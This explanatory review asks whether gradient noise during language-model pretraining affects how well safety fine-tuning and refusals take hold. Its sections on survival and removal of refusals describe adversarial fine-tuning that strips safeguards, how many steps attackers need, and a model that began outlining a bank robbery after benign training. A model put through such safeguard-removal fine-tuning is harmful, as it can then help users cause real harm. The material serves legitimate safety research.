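# Does optimizer noise during pretraining change how safety fine-tuning takes hold?

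## Pretraining noise, safety fine-tuning and the three outcomes in question

A large language model learns in stages. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a robbery. Each adjustment in pretraining is based on an estimate from a small sample of the data, and the random error in that estimate is called gradient noise. Developers control this noise through a few settings, which they normally choose for speed and low prediction error. It is not yet known whether those choices also affect how well a model later learns to refuse and how firmly it keeps refusing, and few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from theory, from pretraining runs scored on general skills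 and from studies of released models, so "noise" and "taking hold" need precise definitions.

### From raw text to a model that refuses

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their training process, which makes their models a convenient example. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), with the model predicting each token from those before it. In mid-training, they used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, with some instruction-style data mixed in. They completed the base model by training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. A base model continues text competently but has had little training in responding to users.

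Post-training supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, while in preference learning it learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes, simplifies this by training on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, using examples or preferences.

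The stages of training have no clear boundaries. Mid-training, for example, has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. The later stages can also be very large. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in mid-training and 330 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Academic experiments use far less fine-tuning data, so an effect of pretraining that appears after a few hundred fine-tuning steps may or may not last through hundreds of billions of tokens.

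### A gradient step and its noise

Training repeatedly makes small corrections to the model's weights. The loss measures how badly the model predicted, and the gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls the size of the step.

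The true gradient is an average over all the training data, which would take too much computation to calculate at each of a million steps. Optimizers instead average over a batch, a random sample of sequences. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the true gradient.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic result that averaging the gradients of B independent examples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides the variance of the estimate by B. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of B example gradients has B times the variance of one. Averaging divides that sum by B, which divides its variance by B², leaving 1/B of the variance of a single example's gradient. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so it is divided only by the square root of B.

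If half of all examples give a weight a gradient of 5 and the other half give it a gradient of −3, the true gradient is 1 and the variance is 16. A batch of one example always misses the true gradient by 4, and half the time it pushes the weight the wrong way. With four examples, the average can be 5, 3, 1, −1 or −3, the variance is 4, and the sign is wrong in 5 batches out of 16. With sixteen examples, the variance is 1, so the typical error falls from 4 to 1, and about one batch in ten has the wrong sign.

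The rule assumes independent examples. McCandlish and colleagues note that if an optimizer draws its batches without replacement from D examples, the variance scales with 1/B − 1/D and vanishes once the batch is the whole dataset. Pretraining corpora are so large that this correction hardly matters. The unit used for batch size matters more. Developers usually count tokens, but neighbouring tokens in one document are closely related, so the number of sequences is closer to the B in the formula. Each batch of the largest *K2-Horizon* model contains 34 million tokens in 4,096 sequences.

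### What each setting changes besides noise

Batch size comes closer than any other ordinary pretraining setting to changing gradient noise alone. At a fixed learning rate, a larger batch reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

Developers choose batch sizes for reasons other than safety, such as lower loss and more efficient training. In small trial models, the K2 Team compared a candidate batch size with one about half as large, using the best of nine learning rates for each. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent, with smaller and less consistent gains on held-out text, so the team cut the planned batch of its largest model from 67 to 34 million tokens. Some developers raise the batch size during a run, because large batches keep more processors busy and have little downside once training is well under way. *Critical Batch Size Revisited*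 (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that reached a slightly better loss this way with 43 per cent fewer steps. A model trained like that has no single batch size, and its gradient noise varies during training.

Even changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate does not perfectly isolate the effect of noise. If the total number of tokens stays the same, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. The optimizer adds a further complication. Nearly all current pretraining uses AdamW, which makes two updates at every step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) write these out separately in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. One moves each weight by a running average of its gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The other, weight decay, shrinks the weight by a small fraction.

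Because the squared gradient includes the noise, a noisier gradient makes the divisor larger and the average step smaller. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, ignore the running averages and approximate the average step as the learning rate divided by √(1 + variance/mean²). For the single weight above, with mean 1 and variance 16/B, this gives an average step of 0.24 times the learning rate for a batch of one and 0.71 times for a batch of sixteen. The larger batch nearly triples the average step even though the learning rate is unchanged.

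For this reason, practitioners usually adjust the learning rate along with the batch size. Under plain gradient descent, they usually scale it in proportion to the batch size, and under Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, they scale it with the square root. When the batch size quadruples, the full rule for Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) doubles the learning rate and also shortens both running averages, so that typical decay constants of 0.9 and 0.95 become 0.6 and 0.8. Tao and colleagues changed only the learning rate as they raised the batch size from about 1 million to 25 million tokens within one run. They saw bends in the loss curve at the later increases, and by trial and error settled on an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.5.

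Retuning the learning rate for each batch size is good practice for getting a low loss, but it can make the effects of noise harder to study. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the ratio of noise to signal in the gradients of more than 400 training runs. In some of their GPT-style language models, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate left the course of that ratio over training nearly unchanged. Like McCandlish and colleagues before them, they treat the learning rate relative to the batch size as a kind of temperature. Retuning may cancel much of the difference in temperature that an experimenter hoped to test.

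The peak learning rate is a less precise way to vary noise because it changes other things too. At any given set of weights, raising it leaves the gradient noise unchanged but scales up the whole update. Random errors and the true gradient both push the weights further, so the run ends at different weights. Weight decay also gets stronger, since AdamW multiplies the shrinkage by the learning rate. The K2 Team tracks this with a timescale, the share of the run over which weight decay discounts earlier weights. It equals the batch size divided by the product of learning rate, weight decay and total tokens. For their 7-billion-parameter model, it is about 5 per cent of the run. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate, with nothing else changed, would make it 10 per cent.

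Comparisons across model sizes have the same problem, because developers generally give larger models lower peak learning rates. In *K2-Horizon*, the peak falls from 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest.

Annealing lowers the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. The older cosine schedule lowers it gradually through most of the run, while warmup-stable-decay (WSD) raises the rate, holds it constant and lowers it only in the last phase. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes decay to between zero and 10 per cent of the peak as common practice. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports continuing the pretraining of two models at a constant rate through two stages, then lowering the rate to a tenth over the third. Smaller steps let the errors of successive batches average out, so the weights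 jitter less and the loss drops, but they also slow all other movement of the weights.

In practice, annealing often coincides with a change in data. The K2 Team ended pretraining at the peak learning rate for all but its smallest model. It then averaged the last few saved copies of the weights, which cancels some of the jitter without lowering the rate, and began mid-training from the average. In the first mid-training stage, the rate returned to the peak and fell to 10 per cent of it over about 1.1 trillion tokens, on a different mix of text and with sequences four times as long. Any difference between the model before and after that stage therefore cannot be attributed to the learning rate alone.

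### Learning to refuse, keeping it and losing it

Saying that safety fine-tuning "takes hold" can mean that a model learns to refuse readily, that it keeps refusing after harmless further training, or that an attacker has to work hard to stop it refusing. Researchers measure these outcomes differently, and a pretraining setting could improve one while worsening another.

Readiness to learn is how much a given amount of safety fine-tuning reduces harmful answers, or how much fine-tuning is needed to reduce them to a given level. Han and colleagues fine-tuned base models on safety examples and scored the outputs with a separate model that rates harmfulness. Other researchers count refusals. A model that refuses everything can score well on either measure, so a sound test also includes harmless requests.

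Survival under benign fine-tuning matters because customers routinely adapt chat models to their own data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially declined to explain how to rob a bank, but began to lay out a plan after 200 steps of training on 1,600 ordinary instruction-following examples. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still declined. The paper measures harmful compliance, the share of 288 harmful requests that a model answers, before and after the benign training. Two language models from different families judged the answers and agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7 per cent of cases for the main fine-tuning method.

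The judging is therefore fairly reliable, but the training is less repeatable. Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26, across three random seeds with the same model and dataset. A gap of a few points between two base models with different pretraining noise would mean little without repeated fine-tuning runs.

Resistance to removal is how well a model's refusals withstand adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone with access to the weights deliberately tries to train them away. One approach is to fix the attacker's resources and measure how harmful the model becomes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try 40 configurations of each attack and report the worst result on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which reflects how compliant, specific and convincing the answers are. They count only attacks that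 lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 10 per cent, since a model too damaged to be useful poses less of a threat.

The alternative is to measure how many training steps or how much data an attacker needs. Published figures run from dozens of steps for fine-tuned safeguards, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The larger figure measures how hard it was to restore dangerous knowledge that the developers had filtered out of the pretraining data, rather than to remove fine-tuned safeguards. Step counts also depend on the attack's learning rate and batch size, and on how hard the tester tried. According to an earlier review cited by Hossain and colleagues, defence papers often claim resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers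 put the best defences at several hundred.

Most pretraining experiments measure none of these outcomes. They measure properties of the base model that might be relevant to them, such as sharpness, forgetting and plasticity. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move; in a flat region, the weights can move some distance without raising the loss much. Forgetting is how much fine-tuning damages what the model learned in pretraining, seen as a higher loss on pretraining text or lower benchmark scores. Plasticity is how well a pretrained model learns a new task with further training.

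These properties do not necessarily carry over to safety, because sharpness and forgetting usually refer to the loss on pretraining text, while refusal comes mostly from later training. A model could keep all its general knowledge through a round of benign fine-tuning and still lose its refusals.

An adaptable base model might learn refusal from a few hundred examples and lose it after a few hundred more, because safety fine-tuning and adversarial fine-tuning are the same procedure applied to different data. It would then do well on learning and badly on resistance to removal. During benign fine-tuning, such a model may change more in response to harmless data, or it may sit in a region flat enough that the change does little harm. An attacker also starts from the weights that safety fine-tuning produced, which may not be as adaptable as the base model's. Settling these questions would take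 base models that differ only in pretraining noise, given identical safety fine-tuning and then scored on all three outcomes.

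## What theory says about noise, flat regions and forgetting

The usual theoretical case for noisy pretraining is that gradient noise steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, and that a model in a flatter region forgets less when fine-tuning changes its weights. If both claims hold, a noisier run should produce a base model that keeps more of what it learned. The claim about forgetting rests on a short algebraic argument with known limits. The claim about noise is weaker, because noise leads to flatter regions only if the loss has a particular shape, and the best-documented flattening effect depends on the learning rate and occurs even without noise.

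### Noise in a bowl of fixed curvature

For a model with a single weight w, the loss L = hw²/2 is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0. Its gradient is hw and its curvature is h, so a large h means a narrow, sharp bowl. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η follows this gradient plus a random error of variance s²/B, where s² is the variance for one example and B is the batch size. Each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηh) and adds noise of variance η²s²/B.

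After enough steps, the shrinking and the kicks balance. The variance V of the weight then satisfies V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²/B, which gives

V = ηs² / (Bh(2 − ηh)).

The average loss is hV/2, or about ηs²/4B when ηh is small. With s² = 16, a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the variance is 0.053 and noise adds 0.026 to the loss. Reducing the batch size to 4 quadruples both the variance and the added loss.

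The loss added by noise depends only weakly on curvature. In a bowl four times as sharp, the weight varies less (0.016 instead of 0.053), but noise still adds 0.031 to the loss. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare this with the equipartition theorem in physics, under which springs at the same temperature have the same average energy, however stiff they are.

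In this calculation, h stays constant. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove the same result for a bowl with many weights in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. At every step, the average position of the noisy runs is exactly where a noiseless run from the same start would be, and the noisier of two runs has the higher expected loss. Noise therefore has no benefit in a bowl of fixed curvature.

Late in pretraining, a real loss can behave much like a quadratic bowl. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter language model and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved copy, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, with its curvature frozen at that point. Early in the run, the approximation failed almost immediately. From the 80 per cent mark, it predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10 per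 cent for at least another 5 per cent of the run. They infer that any flattening by noise is fairly weak by then, since a quadratic with fixed curvature cannot represent it. But they also saw signs that curvature grew as the learning rate decayed, which weakens the inference, because a frozen quadratic can apparently track the loss while the curvature is changing.

Adam responds to noise differently from plain gradient descent. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified version that moves each weight by a fixed amount η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. More noise makes the sign less reliable, which weakens the pull towards the minimum, but the steps stay the same size. When noise dominates the gradient, the added loss is √(π/32) × ηs/√B. Quadrupling the batch halves this loss, whereas plain gradient descent would cut it to a quarter. The square-root rule for retuning Adam's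 learning rate therefore leaves the added loss unchanged.

### How noise could flatten a valley

Keskar and colleagues argued in 2016 that small batches, which make training noisier, lead to flatter minima than large ones, and that flatter minima do better on unseen data. Vyas and colleagues point out that this line of work trained networks on the same data many times. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so there is little gap between performance on seen and unseen text for flatness to close. In single-pass experiments, Vyas and colleagues found no such benefit from noise. The link between flatness and performance on unseen data is also disputed. Flatness could still matter for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves the weights.

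Noise can cause flattening only if the curvature varies from place to place. Liu and colleagues use a valley with two weights, x across it and y along it. Its loss is c(y) + h(y)x²/2, where c(y) is the height of the valley floor and h(y) is the curvature across the valley, which sets how steeply the sides rise. The gradient along the valley includes the term h′(y)x²/2, where h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. Noise pushes x equally to both sides, so x averages zero, but x² averages V, the same variance as in the bowl. This term therefore pushes y steadily towards values where h is smaller.

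With V ≈ ηs²/2Bh, the push has an average size of (ηs²/4B) × h′/h. Training then behaves as if the valley floor had the height c(y) + (ηs²/4B) ln h(y), where the second term penalizes curvature. For a learning rate of 0.1 and s²/B = 1, halving the curvature lowers this second term by 0.017. The run can therefore drift towards a region with half the curvature if the actual floor, c(y), rises by less than 0.017 on the way. Quadrupling the batch size reduces that limit to 0.004, so a much smaller rise is enough to prevent the drift.

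This effect needs noise, and in principle a smaller batch strengthens it, but Liu and colleagues found little sign of it in a language model. They trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, at three different constant learning rates and then brought all the runs to the same final rate. Without the push, runs whose learning rates add up to the same total over all steps should reach about the same loss. The loss curves nearly overlapped. Runs with lower rates reached a slightly lower loss, which suggests that the valley narrows a little as training advances and that the push slows progress slightly. The runs covered only early training, and the test varied the learning rate rather than the batch size. The test also could not detect a push towards flatter ground that left the loss unchanged.

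### The edge of stability

Flattening can also occur without gradient noise. In the one-weight bowl, each noiseless step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηh), so the weight settles only if the curvature h is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, that threshold is 20. With a curvature of 19, the multiplier is −0.9, and the weight jumps from side to side in shrinking steps until it settles. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and each jump is bigger than the last.

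Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest curvature usually rises until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there without training diverging, while the loss keeps falling over longer stretches. They called this the edge of stability. They computed every gradient over all the data, so there was no gradient noise. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) revisits the result. Doubling the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.2 halves 2/η from 20 to 10, so a higher rate keeps the model in a region that is flatter in its sharpest direction.

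One explanation for why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability uses the same term as the noisy valley, h′(y)x²/2. When the curvature passes the ceiling, x swings more widely and x² grows, which pushes the weights along the valley towards lower curvature until the swings shrink. This mechanism requires that the valley's curvature varies along its length and that something, such as noise or overshooting, keeps the weights off the valley floor.

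For AdamW, the ceiling applies to the curvature after the optimizer has rescaled each weight. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive it as (2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β), where η is the learning rate, γ is the weight decay and β is the decay constant of the running average of gradients. At the common value β = 0.9, this is about 38/η. In their small GPT-style models with a WSD schedule, the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near the ceiling while the learning rate was constant, and rose during annealing. They also report rising sharpness during the training of OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. This ceiling does not directly limit the ordinary curvature in the usual formula for forgetting.

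Noise can lower the largest stable learning rate if batches differ in their curvature as well as in their gradients at the bottom of the bowl. The derivation above assumed noise of constant size, which excludes this effect. Suppose the curvature for a single example has variance v around the average h. The squared weight then shrinks on average only if η is below 2h/(h² + v/B). With h = 10 and v = 900, the largest stable learning rate is 0.2 for a very large batch, 0.1 for a batch of 9 and 0.02 for a batch of 1. A small-batch run at a rate of 0.15 cannot stay in that bowl and can settle only where the curvature is lower or more consistent between examples.

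Whether small-batch pretraining reaches such a limit is in dispute. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. For each one, they simulated training on a local quadratic approximation of the loss at a range of learning rates and recorded the rates at which it diverged. Most larger-batch runs were close to the limit, but runs below a certain batch size were not, nor were runs after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

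Meterez and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the learning rate in their simulations, and reached a different conclusion about small batches. The learning rate alone set the limit at 1,024 sequences per batch, but at 1 or 64 sequences the ratio of learning rate to batch size set it, and training ran within a factor of two of that limit. They suggest that the earlier simulations, which ran for no more than 50 steps, processed too few tokens at small batch sizes to reveal the instability. If this plausible explanation is right, gradient noise restricts where small-batch pretraining can settle. However, the evidence comes from one 150-million-parameter model, and the limit depends on both the average curvature and how much curvature varies between batches.

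### Annealing and the river valley

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the pretraining loss as a deep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. While the learning rate is high, the weights bounce between the hillsides as they travel quickly downstream. The measured loss has a river part, which falls as the weights move downstream, and a hill part, which comes from the bouncing. The hill part is the added loss from the one-weight bowl, summed over all the steep directions, and it is proportional to the learning rate. Annealing therefore shrinks the hill part, which explains why the loss in a WSD run falls steeply in the last phase.

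Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They took two copies of the model from a run with a constant learning rate, after 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite hillsides. When they instead annealed the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier copy to the later one.

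Liu and colleagues measured the size of the hill part in a similar model. Over most of the range they tried, the final validation loss was close to 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate. At a rate of 0.0006, bouncing therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the loss. The linear fit failed at very low final rates because the decay phase was too short for the weights to settle.

Wen and colleagues also suggest that the valley's shape comes from how predictable the text is. In their toy language, each sentence names a city and then one of its residents. At the best weights, a city's share of the curvature equals the chance that two randomly drawn residents have different names. That chance is zero if all residents share a name and one half if they are split evenly between two names. Predictable continuations, such as facts, therefore correspond to the flat river, and uncertain ones to the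 steep hillsides. The toy model learns the predictable names during the constant phase, while annealing mainly improves its probabilities for the uncertain ones.

Annealing lowers the hill part of the loss, which comes from bouncing between the valley walls, but it does not widen the valley. It also raises the curvature ceiling, 2/η, so training can enter sharper regions. If the learning rate η falls to a tenth of its peak, the ceiling becomes ten times as high. Yano and colleagues compared schedules with and without decay and found that average curvature in their one-billion-parameter models was two to three times higher after decay. Because annealing both reduces the bouncing and raises the ceiling, comparing annealed and unannealed models cannot by itself separate the effect of noise from that of the learning rate.

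### From flatness to forgetting

Fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ. Close to θ, a standard second-order approximation gives the pretraining loss as

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of the pretraining loss at θ and H, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, assume that long pretraining has made g small and drop the middle term. Directional sharpness is ΔᵀHΔ divided by the squared length of Δ, so the rise in pretraining loss becomes

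forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (directional sharpness).

Suppose fine-tuning moves two base models a distance of 0.1. If the directional sharpness is 2 for one and 4 for the other, the flatter model's loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 2 = 0.01 and the sharper one's by 0.02. If the flatter model's loss started 0.005 higher, it still ends 0.005 lower. A pretraining choice that raises the base model's loss can therefore improve the fine-tuned model.

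The two models break even at a distance of about 0.07, and after a smaller change the sharper model is still better. The amount lost also grows with the square of the distance, so if the flatter model had to move twice as far to learn the same task, it would lose 0.04, twice as much as the sharper one. Flatness therefore helps only if the flatter model doesn't need much larger updates.

Dropping the gradient term is less justified for a model that has not been annealed. In the river-valley picture, such a model is still partway up a hillside, where the gradient is not small. Gentle fine-tuning could move it downhill, as annealing would have, and the resulting drop in pretraining loss would hide some of the forgetting.

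The edge of stability gives a loose limit on forgetting. Directional sharpness is a weighted average of the curvatures along the Hessian's perpendicular directions, with more weight on directions that line up closely with the update. Because it is an average, it cannot exceed the largest curvature. If plain gradient descent holds the largest curvature at 2/η, where η is the pretraining learning rate, the formula limits forgetting to the squared distance divided by η. For a distance of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.1, ten times the loss of the flatter model in the example. Two models with the same limit can therefore forget very different amounts.

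### Where the forgetting formula can mislead

Sharpness depends on the units used to measure the weights, an objection that Watts and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. If we measure the weight in the one-weight bowl as u = 10w instead of w, the loss becomes hu²/200 and the curvature is a hundred times lower, although the model makes the same predictions. The same change in behaviour now takes a movement ten times as long, so the product in the formula is unchanged. Sharpness alone is therefore not a fair way to compare models whose weights differ in scale, as they may after pretraining with different learning rates or weight decay. Adam adds to the problem because the size of its steps depends mainly on the learning rate. At the same learning rate, each step changes a model with larger weights proportionally less, so that model may forget less because it has learned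 less. A fair test compares forgetting between models that do equally well on the new task.

Large updates can also move a model out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Beyond it, the loss may climb faster or more slowly than the formula predicts, and in tests the formula's errors grow with the fine-tuning learning rate. Kalra and colleagues estimated the learning rate above which a model leaves the region around its pretrained weights, then fine-tuned with different mixtures of data. Scores on school mathematics problems improved when the model left that region, but scores on a broad multiple-choice test were better when it stayed.

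Low average curvature may be a poor guide to the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. Yano and colleagues measured the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature over all directions. A hypothetical model with a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in 999 others would have a tenth of the average curvature of a model with a curvature of 1 in all thousand, but it would forget a hundred times more if fine-tuning followed its one sharp direction. Developers cannot easily guard against this during pretraining because they usually don't know which tasks will follow, and the direction also depends on the base model.

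The formula also does not cover refusals. Even if a base model's loss on pretraining text is flat, small weight changes may still erode the refusals it learns in safety fine-tuning.

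## Experiments that change the batch size

Changing the batch size is the most direct way to test whether gradient noise has a lasting effect on a model. When training uses each example only once, researchers have found little sign that noise leads to a different kind of model. Batch size matters more when training repeats its data. Few researchers fine-tuned the models from these experiments, and none appear to have measured refusal.

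### One pass or many

Vyas and colleagues compared training that reuses its data with training that doesn't. They trained an image classifier on five million synthetic pictures and GPT-2 small on web text, using each example at most once. They then trained the same models repeatedly on a small fixed subset, with 50,000 pictures for the classifier and about 100 million tokens for GPT-2 small. Within each comparison, they changed only the batch size and kept the learning rate the same.

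With reused data, all the runs at first followed the single-pass curves, then levelled off, and the noisier small-batch runs levelled off at a lower test loss than the large-batch runs. In single-pass training, the larger batch instead had the lower loss at any given step. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, later found a similar benefit from small batches when they trained image classifiers for 200 passes over two small datasets. The small-batch runs had the highest training loss but the lowest test loss.

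Comparing runs at the same number of steps favours large batches, because a batch of 512 uses eight times as much data per step as a batch of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted their single-pass image runs against the number of examples seen, the larger batches did worse. They found that noise brings no hidden benefit in single-pass training, but this does not mean that developers should use large batches.

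### The golden path

There are two possible reasons why a noisy single-pass run has a higher loss. Noise may have sent it to a different region of the loss landscape, or it may be following the same path as a less noisy run, but with more jitter and slower progress. Vyas and colleagues call this shared path the "golden path". To test which explanation was right, they changed the noise partway through training.

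In one experiment, GPT-2 small trained with 64 sequences per batch for 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the run, and then with 512. After the switch, the loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as a run that had used 512 sequences from the start, but with a delay. When the batch size changed from 512 to 64 instead, the loss jumped and then followed the noisier run's curve. Noise had set the model back somewhat, but there was no sign that it had prevented the model from following the better curve later.

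Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for each possible next token. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. By this measure, the model after the switch to 512 differed from a low-noise model with the same loss about as much as two low-noise models with different random starting weights differed from each other. Without the switch, the difference was larger.

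If large pretraining runs behave the same way, much of the effect of batch size should fade before safety fine-tuning begins, because annealing reduces jitter at the end of pretraining, as a larger batch does. Giving two base models the same safety fine-tuning, with the same batch size and learning rate, should bring their noise levels even closer. This is an extrapolation, because Vyas and colleagues did no fine-tuning and measured nothing related to safety.

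Their evidence also concerns predictions rather than weights. They note that the golden path does not hold for weights in any simple sense, partly because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. Neuron order does not affect fine-tuning, but two models that make the same predictions on ordinary text may also differ in the scale of their weights or in how sharply the loss rises when those weights change. Both properties affect how far fine-tuning changes a model. Optimizer noise could therefore affect refusal even if the golden path is real.

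### Before and after annealing

Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran a larger comparison in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model three times, each time on 608 billion tokens, then trained each model on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate to zero. One run used 1,024 sequences per batch and another used 4,096. The third, a batch-size warmup, began at 1,024 and doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The team scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

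Lower is better in every column below. The question-answering columns give the loss on correct answers to standard test questions, in bits per byte of text.

| Batch size (sequences) | Training loss after pretraining | Training loss after mid-training | Question-answering loss after pretraining | Question-answering loss after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.606 | 2.549 | 1.011 | 1.000 |
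| 4,096 | 2.596 | 2.551 | 1.057 | 1.019 |
| 1,024 rising to 4,096 | 2.589 | 2.543 | 1.032 | 1.008 |

Annealing cut the gap in training loss between the best and worst runs from 0.017 to 0.007, and the two runs with fixed batch sizes swapped places in the ranking. This fits the idea that much of the original difference was jitter. It also means a comparison made before annealing can give the wrong ranking.

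On question answering, the run with the smallest batch did best both times, even though it had the highest training loss before mid-training. Two base models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ in what they do well. But there was only one run of each kind, and the small-batch run took four times as many steps as the large-batch run, so the difference could come from optimizer noise, the number of steps, the learning rate or chance.

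The warmup schedule came from measurements of the critical batch size, the largest batch that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss for a given number of tokens. Merrill and colleagues trained several copies of a saved model for 2 billion tokens, each with a different batch size. They estimated the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences in both the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter models.

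An older shortcut estimates the critical batch size from the gradients alone. It divides the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights, by the squared length of the true gradient. Its estimates for the OLMo models were too small by several orders of magnitude. The shortcut assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, and neither assumption holds in language-model pretraining. A measured ratio of noise to signal is therefore a poor guide to how much the noise affects training.

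### What else changes with the batch size

At a fixed amount of data, changing the batch size also changes the number of steps and affects Adam's running averages. A decay constant, often 0.95, sets how much of the running average of squared gradients is kept at each step. At 0.95, a gradient's influence halves in about 13.5 steps. Those steps cover nearly 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512, but only 13 or 14 at a batch size of one, which makes the average erratic.

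Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, argue that this explains several reports that small batches train poorly. They keep the average's half-life fixed in tokens by raising the decay constant to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. Going from 512 sequences to one changes a decay constant of 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, batches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment with their rule, the small batches did just as well.

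In the paper's experiments with tuned hyperparameters, GPT-2 small reached about the same loss with one sequence per batch as with 512, although the variance of the gradient differed by a factor of 512. The best learning rate for a 30-million-parameter model rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, whereas the usual square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise. A fine-tuning test would need pairs of models with equal loss and very different noise. The paper's own fine-tuning experiment instead started from an existing model, Gemma 3, and varied the batch size during fine-tuning.

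*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) also reports that the best settings depend on the batch size. For an 85-million-parameter model, the best decay constant was 0.999 for batches of up to 512 sequences and 0.95 for larger ones. The best constant for averaging the weights over recent steps was also lower for larger batches. Retuning the settings for each batch size makes the comparison of losses fairer, but the resulting models then differ in several settings. If researchers keep the settings fixed, they may be comparing a well-tuned run with a badly tuned one.

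Fazla and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, with three random seeds for each setting. In the 100-million-parameter model, a small batch gave a lower loss than a large one, 3.461 against 3.514. In the one-billion-parameter model, the large batch was slightly better, at 2.670 against 2.685. A schedule that raised the batch size during training gave the lowest loss at every model size, reaching 2.633 for the largest model. The largest model also scored higher on a common-sense test with this schedule, at 36.5 per cent against 34.9 with the large batch and 33.7 with the small one.

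Fazla and colleagues attribute the benefit to growing gradient noise. When they moved the weights of untrained models in random directions, the gradient variance rose with distance from the starting point. If the same happens during training, noise grows even if the batch size stays constant, and a larger batch is most useful late in the run.

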